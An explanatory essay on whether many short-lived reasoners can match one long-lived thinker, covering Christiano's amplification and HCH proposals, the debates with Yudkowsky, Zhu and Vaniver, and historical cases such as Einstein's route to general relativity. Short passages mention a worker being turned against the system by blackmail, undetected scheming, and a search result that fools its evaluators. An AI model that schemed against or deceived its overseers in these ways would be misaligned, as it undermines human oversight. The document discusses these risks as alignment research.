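# Building deep understanding across reasoners with short contexts

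## The problem of writing a physics textbook with authors who each last one day

Several proposals for training and supervising advanced AI systems divide the work among many short-context reasoners, which are people or models that each work on a problem only briefly or see only a limited amount of text. Together they take on a question that none could answer alone. Most of these proposals date from 2016 to 2018 and originated with Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their operators want.

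In a 2016 essay on what he called capability amplification, Christiano described a task that looked extremely hard. Copies of a person who has never encountered calculus must together write a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and each copy lasts only one day.

Physics students usually need years of calculus, linear algebra and geometry to understand the theory, and Christiano suspected that no sequence of observations could bring his author to the same point within a day. So the book has to come from a group in which nobody understands its subject, rather than from one copy who learns the theory and then writes. For example, a copy explaining that a falling stone follows the straightest available path through curved spacetime has to write "straightest" because "shortest" would be wrong, but it will never have time to learn the mathematics that explains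 why.

Christiano thought the most interesting obstacle to his scheme was concepts slightly too complicated for any individual copy to understand. He thought the usual ways of organising teams offer little help with this. An ordinary team, after all, can have one member study a subject for three years.

### Amplification, HCH and distillation

Amplification means using many calls to a weak reasoner to act as a stronger one. In Christiano's deliberately small example, a person has twenty seconds and a question-answering system, and wants to know whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. When asked directly, the system replies that it doesn't know. So the person asks how solubility is measured, and learns that it is the amount of a substance that dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks about each substance, and learns that a litre of water dissolves 360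 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. The person divides the two amounts and answers that sugar is about six times more soluble.

Every reply in that exchange made sense to the person who asked for it, because anyone who can ask the question can compare two weights. In the textbook case, the replies would be about tensors and curvature, and the author who asked for them could make very little use of them.

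Ought, a non-profit that ran experiments on this kind of teamwork, describes a larger version on its *Factored Cognition* project page. A person with 15 minutes and a computer can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each of whom also has 15 minutes of subjective time. If every copy also gets 100 assistants, the second level has 10,000 people and the tenth has 10²⁰.

Repeating this amplification without end gives HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano imagined a man named Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another, and so on down an infinite tree. Nobody can build HCH, but it is useful as a limit. If the whole tree could not produce the textbook, more rounds of the same amplification will not produce it either.

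How the copies are allowed to communicate matters a good deal. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Alex Zhu (2018) distinguished a weak HCH, whose members can only ask questions and return answers, from a strong HCH, whose members can also write to each other directly and share an external memory. He then considered a problem similar to the textbook one, which was how copies of a person who doesn't know calculus could design a rocket. He expected a weak HCH to struggle, but thought a strong one might manage by keeping the accumulated knowledge in the shared memory while the people acted as workers, much like ants in a colony. He was somewhat confused about the details. Most of the problem lies in those details, because storing the calculus in a shared memory does not explain how people who cannot follow it would use it.

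A tree of 10²⁰ people is too large to run even once. The proposed solution is distillation, which means training a model to give directly the answers that a slower, amplified process produced. Ajeya Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, explained it by analogy with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. A neural network suggests promising moves. A search procedure calls that network many times while looking ahead, and finds better moves than the network would alone. The programmers then train the network to predict the result of the search without searching. In Christiano's scheme, a person directing many copies of a model takes the place of the search, and the trained model becomes the assistant for the next round.

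All of this depends on the factored cognition hypothesis, the claim that people can split hard thinking into small self-contained tasks and give them to workers who do not know the whole. According to Cotra, the full scheme works only if there is some threshold of general ability above which a person with equally able assistants and unlimited time and memory could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve. It also requires at least some human experts to be above that threshold already.

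Zhu defended a similar idea with a chain of estimates. Suppose a person with an IQ of 180, knowing only arithmetic, could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and suppose that each drop of 20 points multiplies the time by 100. A person with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100³ years, or two billion. Every number in that product is a guess. A bigger problem is that the argument assumes one person thinking continuously for two billion years. Christiano's authors get a day each, and the dispute is about whether one of them can pass a day's progress to the next without losing what mattered.

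In other respects the hypothesis is less demanding than it sounds. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei noted in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) that the copies need not collaborate efficiently. If ten of them do even 10% better than one, training can capture the gain and later rounds can add to it. The copies also don't have to work in parallel. Each can start when the previous one has finished, so tasks that a large team couldn't do by working simultaneously remain possible in principle.

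### Why anyone would accept short contexts

One reason not to simply let the authors live longer is that training data for long tasks arrives slowly. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A model could learn to predict how such systems fare in the long run, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive.

The same arithmetic applies to samples of human work. At 250 working days a year, ten years of one person's work gives 2,500 one-day samples or one ten-year sample. Hiring a thousand people multiplies both figures by a thousand, but the ten-year samples still take ten years to collect. *The Scale Problem in AI*, an essay on how long a stretch of activity AI systems can learn to handle, says more generally that the time needed to collect training data grows in proportion to the length of the task. In the essay's view,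 this wait was not yet the binding constraint on AI development, so the argument is strongest for tasks lasting years and weak for tasks lasting a week.

Short steps may also take fewer examples to learn. Christiano and colleagues tested this on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, the model had to say where an item *x* ends up after *k* applications of a permutation σ, a fixed reshuffling of 64 items. A worker who cannot see the whole permutation can still make progress by halving the problem, because σ²ᵏ(*x*) = σᵏ(σᵏ(*x*)). The worker asks where *x* lands after *k* shuffles, then where that item lands after *k* more. A hand-written program stood in for the human expert and demonstrated such splits. Across the five puzzles, the model needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to this expert, whereas learning from the correct final answers took tens of millions of examples. But somebody already knew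 how to split each puzzle. The researchers said their results gave no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, and no one has a similar rule for splitting up general relativity.

Short steps can also make the work easier to inspect. Ought's *Factored Cognition* primer contrasts systems that people supervise step by step with systems that they judge only by final results. A supervisor who sees only the finished product has to be able to judge a whole textbook on general relativity, while one who sees each step judges fifteen minutes of work at a time, with no months of private thought behind it. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session, Ought added that smaller component models leave less room for undetected scheming, and that well-specified tasks make it easier to gather feedback and probe for failures. These are reasons to expect easier oversight, but they assume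 that approving the steps teaches a supervisor something about the whole.

Security is a reason to make the contexts even shorter. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) described a fear that some input, perhaps a misleading argument or blackmail, could turn one worker against the system, and that this worker would then pass the attack on to others. Christiano's answer was to restrict workers to a set of possible messages small enough for the designers to verify. He guessed that 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and 10³⁰ probably unsafe. Saunders converted that range into roughly 10 to 38 words of typical English.

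If the person can receive only a finite list of inputs, Saunders observed, one could record their response to each and replace them with a lookup table. Anyone who expects the very short version to work must therefore expect that a large enough arrangement of table lookups could write the textbook. There is also no obvious way to bring in tacit knowledge, which people can use but have not put into words. Saunders ended up more nervous about the approach than before.

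### Short time, little text, no memory

Arguments about these schemes often run together three limits that need different remedies.

The difficulty in Christiano's story comes from the authors' short working time. An entire physics library would help them little, because their day would end before they had learned calculus. Saunders called a worker "high bandwidth" if they have between 15 minutes and a day and can read as much as that time allows. He posed a smaller version of the puzzle, asking whether people who do not know the material could solve a problem from a mathematics textbook by delegating, if each had 15 minutes to spend on the book.

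Being able to see only a little text at once is a handicap separate from a lack of time. A person allowed to see only 38 words can study them for a month and still not know what the rest of the page contains. Passing along pointers, short labels that stand for stored material, may help.

Having no memory of earlier work is a separate limitation from having little time to work. A physicist with thirty years of training may write an excellent page about a problem in one afternoon. A beginner with three free years may well learn general relativity from the library, even with no record of what colleagues have tried. Christiano's authors lack both the physicist's years of training and the beginner's free time, and this combination makes the textbook so hard for them.

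A language model is limited by its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. If a person reads or thinks through about 40,000 tokens a day (a token is a word or a fragment of one), a month of work comes to 1.2 million tokens and three years to 44 million. A model with a 44-million-token window could in principle hold a whole three-year apprenticeship in context. With a smaller window, it would have to rely on notes or further training. Unlike Christiano's author, a model trained on a great deal of text has already encountered general relativity. A fair version of the textbook problem for such a model would be to write a textbook on a field that nobody has yet written up.

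### What would count as understanding

The textbook alone is weak evidence of deep understanding, because copies with a library could transcribe a good one. A more useful working test is whether the group can answer the questions, and find the further results, that a long-trained expert could. For general relativity, that would include telling a student why a clock runs slow near a star, finding the faulty step in a derivation, and working out orbits around an object that no existing book treats. The test does not require any one copy to grasp the theory, because that requirement would settle the dispute in advance. It also doesn't limit the resources the group uses, because distillation is supposed to reduce them later.

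A group could pass this test by running a program that none of its members understands, since, as Zhu pointed out, the members of a strong HCH can carry out any computation. Whether the group can reach the understanding is therefore a separate question from whether anyone can check it. Zhu illustrated the gap with an operator who wants to raise YouTube's revenue. One set of workers proposes raising the number of views, and another set, which never learned what the views were for, counts each view three times.

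Checking gets harder when the concepts are unfamiliar. *Amplification Discussion Notes* (2018) records an online conversation in which Christiano discussed how a system can stay aligned when it reasons with concepts that its human members cannot understand. He had no general answer, but he suggested searching through many candidate concepts and testing each one. For example, a group that wants a notion of "elegance" to guide its search for proofs can measure how well a candidate notion separates promising lines of inquiry from poor ones. It can also ask what else people would infer from hearing that a proof is elegant, and check that they accept those inferences. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who worked on factored cognition at Ought, then asked what happens when the person also lacks the concepts of "proof" and "inquiry" and has had to acquire them by the same procedure. He added that examples are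 little help here, because any example people can discuss is built from concepts they already know well.

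## The case that many short-lived thinkers cannot replace one long-lived thinker

Christiano had challenged his critics to name a bottleneck that his kind of system could not get past, and Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) named one in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of AI alignment. He published the essay with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs.

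Yudkowsky's test case uses copies of one agent, each running for at most a day. The agent is bright but starts out knowing only arithmetic, and can understand algebra by evening. He asked how a system of these agents could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks. He ruled out having the agents work through the steps of an intelligent program by hand, because the program would then be doing the thinking.

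Hessian-free optimization reduces a network's error by taking long steps in directions where the slope of the error changes slowly and short steps where it changes fast. The full table of these changes in slope, called the Hessian, has a row and a column for every adjustable number in the network, so a network with a million adjustable numbers would have a Hessian with a trillion entries. The method computes only the Hessian's effect on one chosen direction at a time, so it never has to write out the whole table.

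Yudkowsky wanted an example of an idea with no everyday metaphor, and he chose Hessian-free optimization. A teacher can explain a second derivative to a beginner as acceleration, and the beginner can use that explanation. Yudkowsky knew of no comparable metaphor that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimization in an engineering design. Even if there were one, he thought a person who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it. He admitted that the example was slightly obsolete, because people had stopped using the method.

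The method's history makes the task look a little more gradual. In *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, Martens (2010) started from a technique that optimization researchers had studied for decades. Existing versions failed on neural networks, so he changed them piece by piece. One of his rules adjusts a parameter that keeps the method's steps conservative. The parameter rises by half when the method's local approximation of the error predicts badly, and falls by a third when it predicts well. A relay of short-lived workers could plausibly test rules like that one after another. But Martens began with calculus and a research literature, and Yudkowsky's agents have to reach that point first.

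Yudkowsky pointed out that a Go program can judge its progress by an outside standard, whether it wins games, whereas an amplified person has only their own judgement to tell whether their answers are improving. Amplification can therefore go no further than that judgement would eventually go. Christiano agreed that amplification could not beat letting a person think for as long as they liked, but he didn't consider this a strong objection because he expected even people with little time to converge on good enough answers. Yudkowsky thought a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do nice things, but he was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

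### A week each, or ten minutes each

Zhu, whose FAQ on the scheme appeared the same year, tried in the comments to specify how much thinking time would be too little. He used the example of working out how to upload a human mind to a computer and run it at 10,000 times normal speed. He thought that however the group divided this problem, solving it would take the equivalent of at least a year of general reasoning by a competent scientist.

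Christiano questioned the claim that 100,000 scientists thinking for a week each, one after another, could not match one scientist thinking for a year. He saw plenty of work to divide in a problem like uploading, where there are several approaches to consider, each approach has many constraints to check, and each model of the brain has to fit many separate observations. But he could imagine the claim being right for problems that need unusual creativity, or complex concepts that people have to handle intuitively.

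Zhu conceded that he would be surprised if the 100,000 scientists fell short, and he found it plausible that large teams with a week per person could reproduce any intellectual progress that humans have made. But he doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist's week, unless they acted as "human transistors", carrying out steps of a process that none of them understood. He was even more doubtful about two minutes each, however many scientists there were. He had not thought hard about the exact threshold and said he might change it.

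Zhu trusted the 100,000 scientists but not the ten million because of how much one person can absorb in the time they have. The ten million have the larger advantage in total working time. Assuming a 40-hour week and a 50-week year, the 100,000 put in 2,000 times as many hours as the single scientist they have to match, and the ten million put in about 42,000 times as many as theirs. Drawing on a short story about alchemists, Zhu guessed that a scientist could take in a good digest of all earlier work in a day or two and spend the rest of the week adding to it. The ten million have only ten minutes each, which is too short for anyone to absorb such a digest.

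The one-week threshold therefore depends on the size of the digest. In a field where newcomers need eight days to catch up, a scientist with one week would run out of time, just as one with ten minutes would.

### Partial results that do not fit in a note

Another commenter, Vaniver, argued that good digests may not exist for the problems that matter most. Someone searching for a solution keeps in mind where they are, where they have been, and which directions seemed promising along the way. Vaniver called this "wide" state. If that state can't be compressed, each new scientist spends the week absorbing earlier work, has no time to make progress, and hands over to a successor who does the same.

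Vaniver's example of a search that does compress was the simplex algorithm, a method for problems such as finding the most profitable mix of products that a factory can make with limited wood and labour. It keeps a table of numbers, called the tableau, that describes the current plan and what the factory would gain or lose by changing it. Each step exchanges one element of the plan for another and updates the table. A worker who receives the table can carry out the next step without knowing the earlier ones, because the table contains everything from the history that affects what to do next. A worker with ten minutes could not read a table with a million entries, but needs only a few of its rows and columns to choose a step, and others can share the updating.

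He illustrated the difficulty with game search. Suppose each worker examines one position, passes the possible next positions to others, and reports a verdict to the worker above. This works if the branches are independent. But a player who studies one line of play often learns something that changes how they see another. A program that refined its intuitions during a game would need direct links between branches, and a tree of people who only ask and answer questions doesn't have them.

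Christiano replied that the group could spread the wide state over many workers, although he agreed that nobody yet knew whether this would work. He added that a worker who needs something from another branch can pose a question that has that whole branch worked out again. Doing this repeatedly would be absurdly wasteful if anyone had to run the full tree, but in his scheme training runs only a small piece of the tree and a trained model supplies the rest.

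The second reply addresses the overhead of sideways links but doesn't explain how a worker knows which branch to ask about. When a chess player notices that a trap on the left of the board resembles one they saw an hour ago on the right, the useful step is noticing the resemblance, which they could not have requested in advance. Workers could routinely ask whether anything elsewhere resembles what they have found, but they would need to describe it in a way that reveals the resemblance.

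Christiano wanted critics to name a specific piece of scientific understanding that short-lived people could not divide among themselves. Vaniver argued from an intuition about creative science and engineering, and the exchange contains no worked example from either field.

### A skill that the group provably cannot reach

An appendix to Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2019), a republication of the 2016 essay that posed the textbook problem, proves that the group fails in at least one artificial case. In his discussion with Zhu, Christiano credited Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on the scheme, with pointing out the argument.

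Suppose a person's brain holds a function *f* that assigns a random 0 or 1 to every finite string of bits. The only way to learn a value is to read the string to the person, one bit per second, and then ask. Let *N* be the length of one round of amplification in seconds, so *N* is 86,400 for a one-day round.

Let 𝓛 be the set of all policies (ways of turning inputs into outputs) that someone could carry out with unlimited access to the values of *f* on strings of up to *N* bits. The proof has two steps.

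1. Amplifying a policy in 𝓛 gives another policy in 𝓛. The amplified policy combines calls to the old policy with whatever the person contributes during the round. The old policy needs only values for strings of up to *N* bits, by assumption. The person cannot hear more than *N* bits before the round ends, so the same values are enough to reproduce their contribution as well.
2. No policy in 𝓛 can work out *f* for a string of *N* + 1 bits. The values are random, so knowing all of them for shorter strings reveals nothing about a longer one. The group can only guess, and it will be right half the time.

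The copies never leave 𝓛, however many of them work on the problem and however many rounds they go through. A person who lived one second longer could give the answer. Christiano calls any barrier of this kind an obstruction. It divides the possible policies into a lower and an upper part, such that amplification can never raise a policy from the lower part to the level of any policy in the upper part.

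No real brain could store such a function, because it has a separate random value for each of the 2⁸⁶⁴⁰¹ strings of 86,401 bits. A real brain would have to compute the values from something much smaller, and the group might then discover how. So the proof shows that a skill can be out of reach in principle, but not that any human skill is.

The realistic counterpart is an ability that a person learned through practice and can use only when their brain receives the same inputs as when they learned it. A scientist might be able to use the most important part of their training only while holding a whole hypothesis in mind, and then no series of small questions would bring it out.

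How much this matters depends on what the hidden function contains. Christiano did not mind losing random bits, because other random bits would work as well. He thought losing complex facts about a person's values was tolerable, since a system could remain under human control with only a basic grasp of them and learn the rest later. He worried most about losing a function that encodes how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because a system without it might lose out to one that has it.

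When the argument came up again in 2018, Christiano replied that the group can learn the skill from data instead of recovering it from the expert. For example, a doctor who has spent twenty years reading X-rays may have an ability to spot tumours that is impossible to extract by questioning, but she learned it from images and from what later happened to the patients. If the group has the same records and a good general method of learning from data, it can develop a comparable ability without her. Christiano had never expected amplification to supply facts about the world without contact with it. He wanted the group to converge on a good policy for turning data into behaviour. He said the test is whether people who had never trained at the task would still be "universal", meaning able as a group to reach arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour in the limit.

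A group of short-lived thinkers could plausibly acquire skills that come from records. But a mathematician's feel for a problem may come from a year of failed attempts that exist only in memory, so the group would have to make similar attempts itself and learn from them. We can't assume that people who each have a day can do this, because that is the question the factored cognition hypothesis is about.

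### Using a formalism and finding one

In an earlier round of the argument, Yudkowsky offered calculus as something that short-lived people could not divide among themselves. Christiano answered that people can divide up anything they can formalise, because they can easily distribute the formal statements, and intuition only helps them reach quickly what they would reach slowly by formal methods.

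The textbook problem is a fair test of this. Suppose the authors have the equations of general relativity in their library. The equation for the path of a falling body contains 40 coefficients, each calculated from the description of spacetime by a fixed recipe of differentiation, multiplication and addition. An author who knows algebra could learn enough of the recipe in a day to work out one coefficient for a simple case. Other authors could check it, and others could combine the results into an orbit. The group could also find a faulty step in a derivation by giving each step to a different author. Together, these tasks cover a good part of what a trained physicist can do with the theory, though they would take the group an enormous amount of work.

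Writing a clear explanation is harder, because writers can't tell from the equations which consequences a student needs to learn first. They could still draft many versions and try them on readers who have not seen the material.

None of this helps a group whose library lacks general relativity, because there are no formal statements to hand out until somebody has the idea of treating gravity as the curvature of spacetime. Yudkowsky had asked about inventing a method, and Christiano's answer about formalisation covers only how to use a theory the group already has.

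Christiano separately suggested that a group could make discoveries by replacing a stroke of insight with a brute-force search, in which some workers propose candidates, perhaps at random, and others evaluate them. Evaluating a theory of gravity looks manageable, since workers can compute a predicted orbit and compare it with the observed one. The search looks much harder. If a theory involves 20 independent choices with ten options each, there are 10²⁰ candidates, as many as there are people at the tenth level of Ought's tree. People with good intuitions would propose better candidates than random ones, but the one-day authors lack those intuitions. Christiano also warned that a powerful search might find a candidate that fools the evaluators.

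### One person for a hundred years, or a tree of people for an hour

The intuition that many short-lived people might match one long-lived person comes from decisions such as where to buy a house. A buyer might consider hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and every neighbourhood has dozens of features that matter, such as safety and price. A buyer with enough time would visit every neighbourhood, but one with many clones could send a clone to look at each feature of each neighbourhood. Other clones would combine the reports into a verdict on each neighbourhood. The neighbourhoods would then be compared in pairs, with the worse of each pair eliminated, until one remained.

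This works because the buyer can write down at the start what to look for. A person who spent years visiting all the neighbourhoods themselves might realise after the fortieth that they mostly wanted to live near their sister, and would then approach the remaining visits differently. Researchers often change what they are looking for partway through in the same way.

Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, based his case against HCH on this point. He compared a person at the top of an HCH tree, who has perhaps an hour, with one person who thinks about the same question for a hundred years. Both break the question into smaller ones, but the long-lived thinker can alternate between asking and solving millions of times, and each answer can improve the next question. The person in the tree gets excellent answers but has time for only a few rounds. Everything learned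 lower in the tree also has to pass through text on its way up, and much of what turns out to matter may never reach the top.

Harth put the first difficulty into a simple model. Let *y* be a person's progress on a question, which they solve when *y* reaches the question's difficulty. If each answer added a fixed share of the difficulty, the same number of answers would do for any question, however hard. He considered this absurd. One well-chosen question can take someone most of the way through an easy exercise, whereas learning what a technical term means is only a small step in a harder one, and a single answer gets them almost nowhere on a famous open problem. It seemed more plausible to him that each answer adds a fraction *c* of the progress made so far, because people who understand more ask better questions. Starting from *y* = 1, progress after *t* answers is then

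*y* = (1 + *c*)ᵗ.

Suppose the person in the tree asks 60 questions in their hour, and each answer increases their progress by 10%. Their progress grows about 300-fold. The long-lived thinker has to answer every question alone, at one a minute, and gains only a thousandth as much from each. After an hour they have made almost no progress, but after about 24 working weeks they catch up, with most of the hundred years left.

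Under the same formula, a relay of short-lived workers can make unlimited progress even if most of it is lost at every hand-off. If each worker multiplies progress by 300 but passes on only 1% of it, the next one still starts three times further ahead than the last. This result depends on treating understanding as a single number, because a worker can always pass on a hundredth of a number. With wide state, a hundredth of the partial results may be worth nothing. The model is therefore a good argument against relying on a person who starts from scratch each time, but it is weak evidence about workers who leave each other notes.

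Harth tentatively concluded that an HCH tree would not be superintelligent. He thought that letting its members pass around references to one another would help with missing context but not with much else. He was 85% confident that Ought would not manage the equivalent of solving a textbook's hardest exercise using people who were new to the material and had at most 30 minutes each. Before writing the essays, he would have put his confidence between 50% and 60%.

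### The forecast and its follow-up

Christiano had wanted to settle the matter by experiment from the start. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, he wrote that people with moderate training and experience had a good chance of learning to break tasks like designing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces, without acting as human transistors. He expected good demonstrations within about one to two years.

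He did not expect anyone to carry out a hard task in full, because it would have far too many pieces. One possibility was to let machine learning do most of the small steps, but that would have to wait for better models. The other was to leave parts of the reasoning as stubs. An ordinary person would fill in the answer to each stub, and a sceptic could challenge any of them and have the group work that part out in detail. This would test only the parts that somebody challenged, but it needed no new technology.

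Two years later, a reader asked whether the demonstrations had arrived. Christiano said that work on a set of physics problems was making reasonable progress and he was happy with it overall, though it was much slower than he had hoped. He thought these problems were easier than designing Hessian-free optimization, which he didn't count among the harder cases. Enough progress on them would still satisfy the spirit of his forecast.

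The delay had changed his mind mostly about people, institutions and getting things done, and he accepted that others might draw different lessons from it. He invited readers to check again in a year and, if even the easy cases did not look much better, to count that as further evidence against him.

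## How much of a long discovery had to happen in sequence

Christiano's demonstrations were slow to arrive, but the history of science offers another kind of evidence. Einstein took eight years to get from his first idea about gravity to the equations of general relativity. A relay of short-lived workers would have to reproduce a very long chain of reasoning if every month of those years built on the month before, but the chain may be short enough for them to pass along if much of the time went on other things.

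A step in a discovery is serial if nobody could have started it before the previous result existed. Other steps are parallel searches, where people can already state the question and try several answers at once. Others are importable, because somebody elsewhere has done the work and the discoverer only has to find and learn it. The serial depth of a discovery is the number of serial steps in it, which can be small even when the discovery took years.

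### Einstein's path to general relativity

In 1907 Einstein was writing a review of special relativity, his theory of space and time for observers in steady motion, and wanted to explain why all objects fall at the same rate. He proposed that gravity is equivalent to acceleration, so that a person in a closed box cannot tell whether the box is standing on the ground or accelerating through empty space. According to *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity* (Straumann, 2011), he then worked mainly on quantum physics and published nothing more about gravity until 1911, though he later recalled thinking about the problem constantly from 1909.

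Einstein returned to gravity when he realised that astronomers might be able to see the sun bend starlight. If gravity is equivalent to acceleration, the speed of light must vary from place to place in a gravitational field. Early in 1912 he published an equation that used the speed of light to describe the field. Within weeks he found a fault in it and published a replacement, in which the field's own energy acts as a source of gravity.

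Einstein's next step was to describe gravity with the metric, which gives the separation between neighbouring points of spacetime and in general takes ten numbers at each point. Few documents survive from this step, but Tilman Sauer suggests in *Marcel Grossmann and his contribution to the general theory of relativity* (2013) that rotation led Einstein to it. Describing gravity as a rotating observer would see it takes more than one number at each point.

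When Einstein moved to Zurich in August 1912, he was looking for equations for the metric that keep the same form in any system of coordinates, a property physicists call general covariance. He didn't know whether such equations existed, so he asked Marcel Grossmann, a former classmate who had become a professor of mathematics. *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* (Weinstein, 2023) reports that Einstein had skipped many of his mathematics lectures as a student and relied on Grossmann's notes for the exams. In Weinstein's account, Grossmann came back the next day and told him to use Riemann's geometry of curved spaces. Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita had published a comprehensive calculus for it in 1901.

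Grossmann found the literature, and Sauer also credits him with recognising that the metric is a tensor, an array of numbers that changes by a fixed rule when the coordinates change. He may also have independently invented the Ricci tensor, which summarises curvature and does not appear in the 1901 paper.

Einstein recorded the search that followed in a notebook. He tried setting the Ricci tensor equal to a tensor that describes matter, but this forced the density of matter to be the same everywhere, so the theory could not describe a star. He fixed the problem by adding a term. He now had the equations that the finished theory gives for weak gravity, about three years early. He gave them up because they implied that space is slightly curved around a weak, unchanging source of gravity, and he was convinced that it had to be flat. As Straumann points out, Einstein had warned in an earlier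 paper that this assumption might prove wrong.

The notebook also contains the equations that Einstein would publish on 4 November 1915. *Arch and scaffold* (Janssen and Renn, 2015) explains why he passed them over. To compare them with Newton's theory, he had to choose special coordinates in which some of the terms drop out. Physicists now can choose different coordinates for each calculation. Einstein treated his choice as a permanent part of the theory, and the shortened equations no longer worked for a rotating observer.

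In June 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published different equations, which held only in a restricted class of coordinates. Historians call this the *Entwurf* theory, from the German for "outline". Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tested it on Mercury, whose orbit turns by 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. The new equations gave only 5/12 of that, or about 18 seconds.

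That August Einstein found an argument that seemed to show he had been right to give up general covariance. He considered a region of spacetime, the "hole", that contains no matter. If a gravitational field satisfies generally covariant equations, so does a second field made by smoothly moving the first field's values to different points, only inside the hole. The matter outside is the same for both fields, so Einstein concluded that under such equations matter would not determine the field. He later understood that the two fields describe the same physical situation, and in January 1916 he wrote to Besso that everything in the argument had been correct except the conclusion.

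Einstein abandoned the *Entwurf* theory in the autumn of 1915. In September he found that its equations didn't work for a rotating observer. In October he discovered a mistake in his proof that no other equations were possible. He then changed his definition of the gravitational field from a single term to a sum of three, which took him back to equations from the notebook. He published these on 4 November and revised them twice in three weeks. On 18 November he accounted for the full 43 seconds of Mercury's motion, and on 25 November he presented the final equations.

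| Step | Date | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence of gravity and acceleration | 1907 | Serial | It built on special relativity, and the later steps built on it |
| Variable speed of light, then the metric | 1911–12 | Serial | Both came from working out what equivalence implies |
| Tensor calculus | 1912 | Importable | Most of it had been in print since 1901 |
| Choice among candidate equations | 1912–13 | Searchable in parallel | Different people could have tested different candidates |
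| Hole argument | 1913 | Detour | The final theory did not need it |
| Tests of the *Entwurf* equations | 1913–15 | Searchable in parallel | Anyone with the published equations could have run them |
| New definition of the field, then the final equations | 1915 | Partly serial | Historians disagree about how much it owed to the *Entwurf* work |

About three and a half of the eight years passed before Einstein came back to gravity in 1911, and he spent nearly two and a half more on the *Entwurf* theory. Everything else took about two years.

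Straumann treats the *Entwurf* period as almost three years lost to an error of judgement. Janssen and Renn see it as a scaffold. While developing the theory, Einstein built a general method for deriving field equations and checking that they conserve energy, and in 1915 he kept the method and replaced one definition inside it. On this account, some of the work had to come first, but it didn't have to take so long. The check Einstein made in September 1915 needed only the equations from June 1913, so a second researcher could have made it two years earlier.

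David Hilbert's work on gravitation is close to a natural experiment in handing over a problem. Einstein lectured on the *Entwurf* theory in Göttingen for a week in the summer of 1915, and Hilbert, his host, presented field equations of his own on 20 November, less than five months later. But Janssen and Renn report that the page proofs of Hilbert's paper are in important ways closer to the *Entwurf* theory than to the final one. Hilbert had accepted Einstein's mistaken hole argument, so he restricted the coordinates as Einstein had.

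### Darwin and Wiles

In the spring of 1837 the ornithologist John Gould told Charles Darwin that the mockingbirds Darwin had brought back from different Galápagos islands belonged to separate species. That July Darwin opened his first notebook on how species change, and he soon sketched a branching tree of descent. He also tried out ideas that he later dropped, such as that species have a fixed lifespan as individuals do. In September 1838 he read Thomas Malthus's essay on population, which argues that people multiply faster than their food supply. He saw that if animals and plants do the same, those with favourable variations will tend to survive.

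Only part of Darwin's discovery of natural selection had to happen in sequence. Malthus's essay had been in print for forty years when Darwin read it in 1838, and several people could have tried out different mechanisms at the same time. The essay helped Darwin because he already believed that species change and was looking for a cause. Many others had read it without getting a similar idea. Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* 21 years later, after gathering a mass of evidence and spending eight years on barnacles.

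The proof of Fermat's last theorem looks more like a single long line of thought. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, a family of cubic equations that Andrew Wiles had studied since his doctorate. Wiles began work on the conjecture that summer, mostly alone and in secret. In 1991 he set aside an approach based on Iwasawa theory and took up a method that Victor Kolyvagin and Matthias Flach had recently developed. He announced a proof in June 1993.

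Six referees divided the manuscript, and questions from one, Nick Katz, exposed a gap in the part that used the newer method. Richard Taylor, a former student of Wiles, joined him in January 1994 to repair it. That September, while trying to understand exactly why the method failed, Wiles saw that the reason was what he needed to make his abandoned approach work. He and Taylor wrote a second paper that supplied the missing step.

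Ribet's theorem and the Kolyvagin–Flach method came from other mathematicians, and the checking was easy to divide. The final repair is harder to divide because it joined two approaches Wiles had worked on years apart and depended on knowing in detail what was wrong with each. Of these three discoveries, it comes closest to the "wide" state Vaniver described, in which partial results have to stay together. A successor with good notes on both failures might have seen the same connection, but nobody writing the notes in 1991 could have known which details of the first failure would matter.

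### Discoveries that several people made

In 1858, Alfred Russel Wallace sent Darwin an essay containing the same theory of natural selection that Darwin had developed. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) lists this case alongside calculus, which Newton and Leibniz formulated independently, and the periodic table, which several researchers discovered.

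The sociologist Robert Merton thought such "multiples" were the normal pattern. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he suggested that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn to the problem. One of his examples, retold in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, is Henry Cavendish, who left many of his discoveries unpublished. Other scientists made them again without knowing of his work.

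Merton thought that others would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that this would have taken many people with varying degrees of talent. On this view, one genius is equivalent to many lesser scientists, which is close to what Christiano hopes for.

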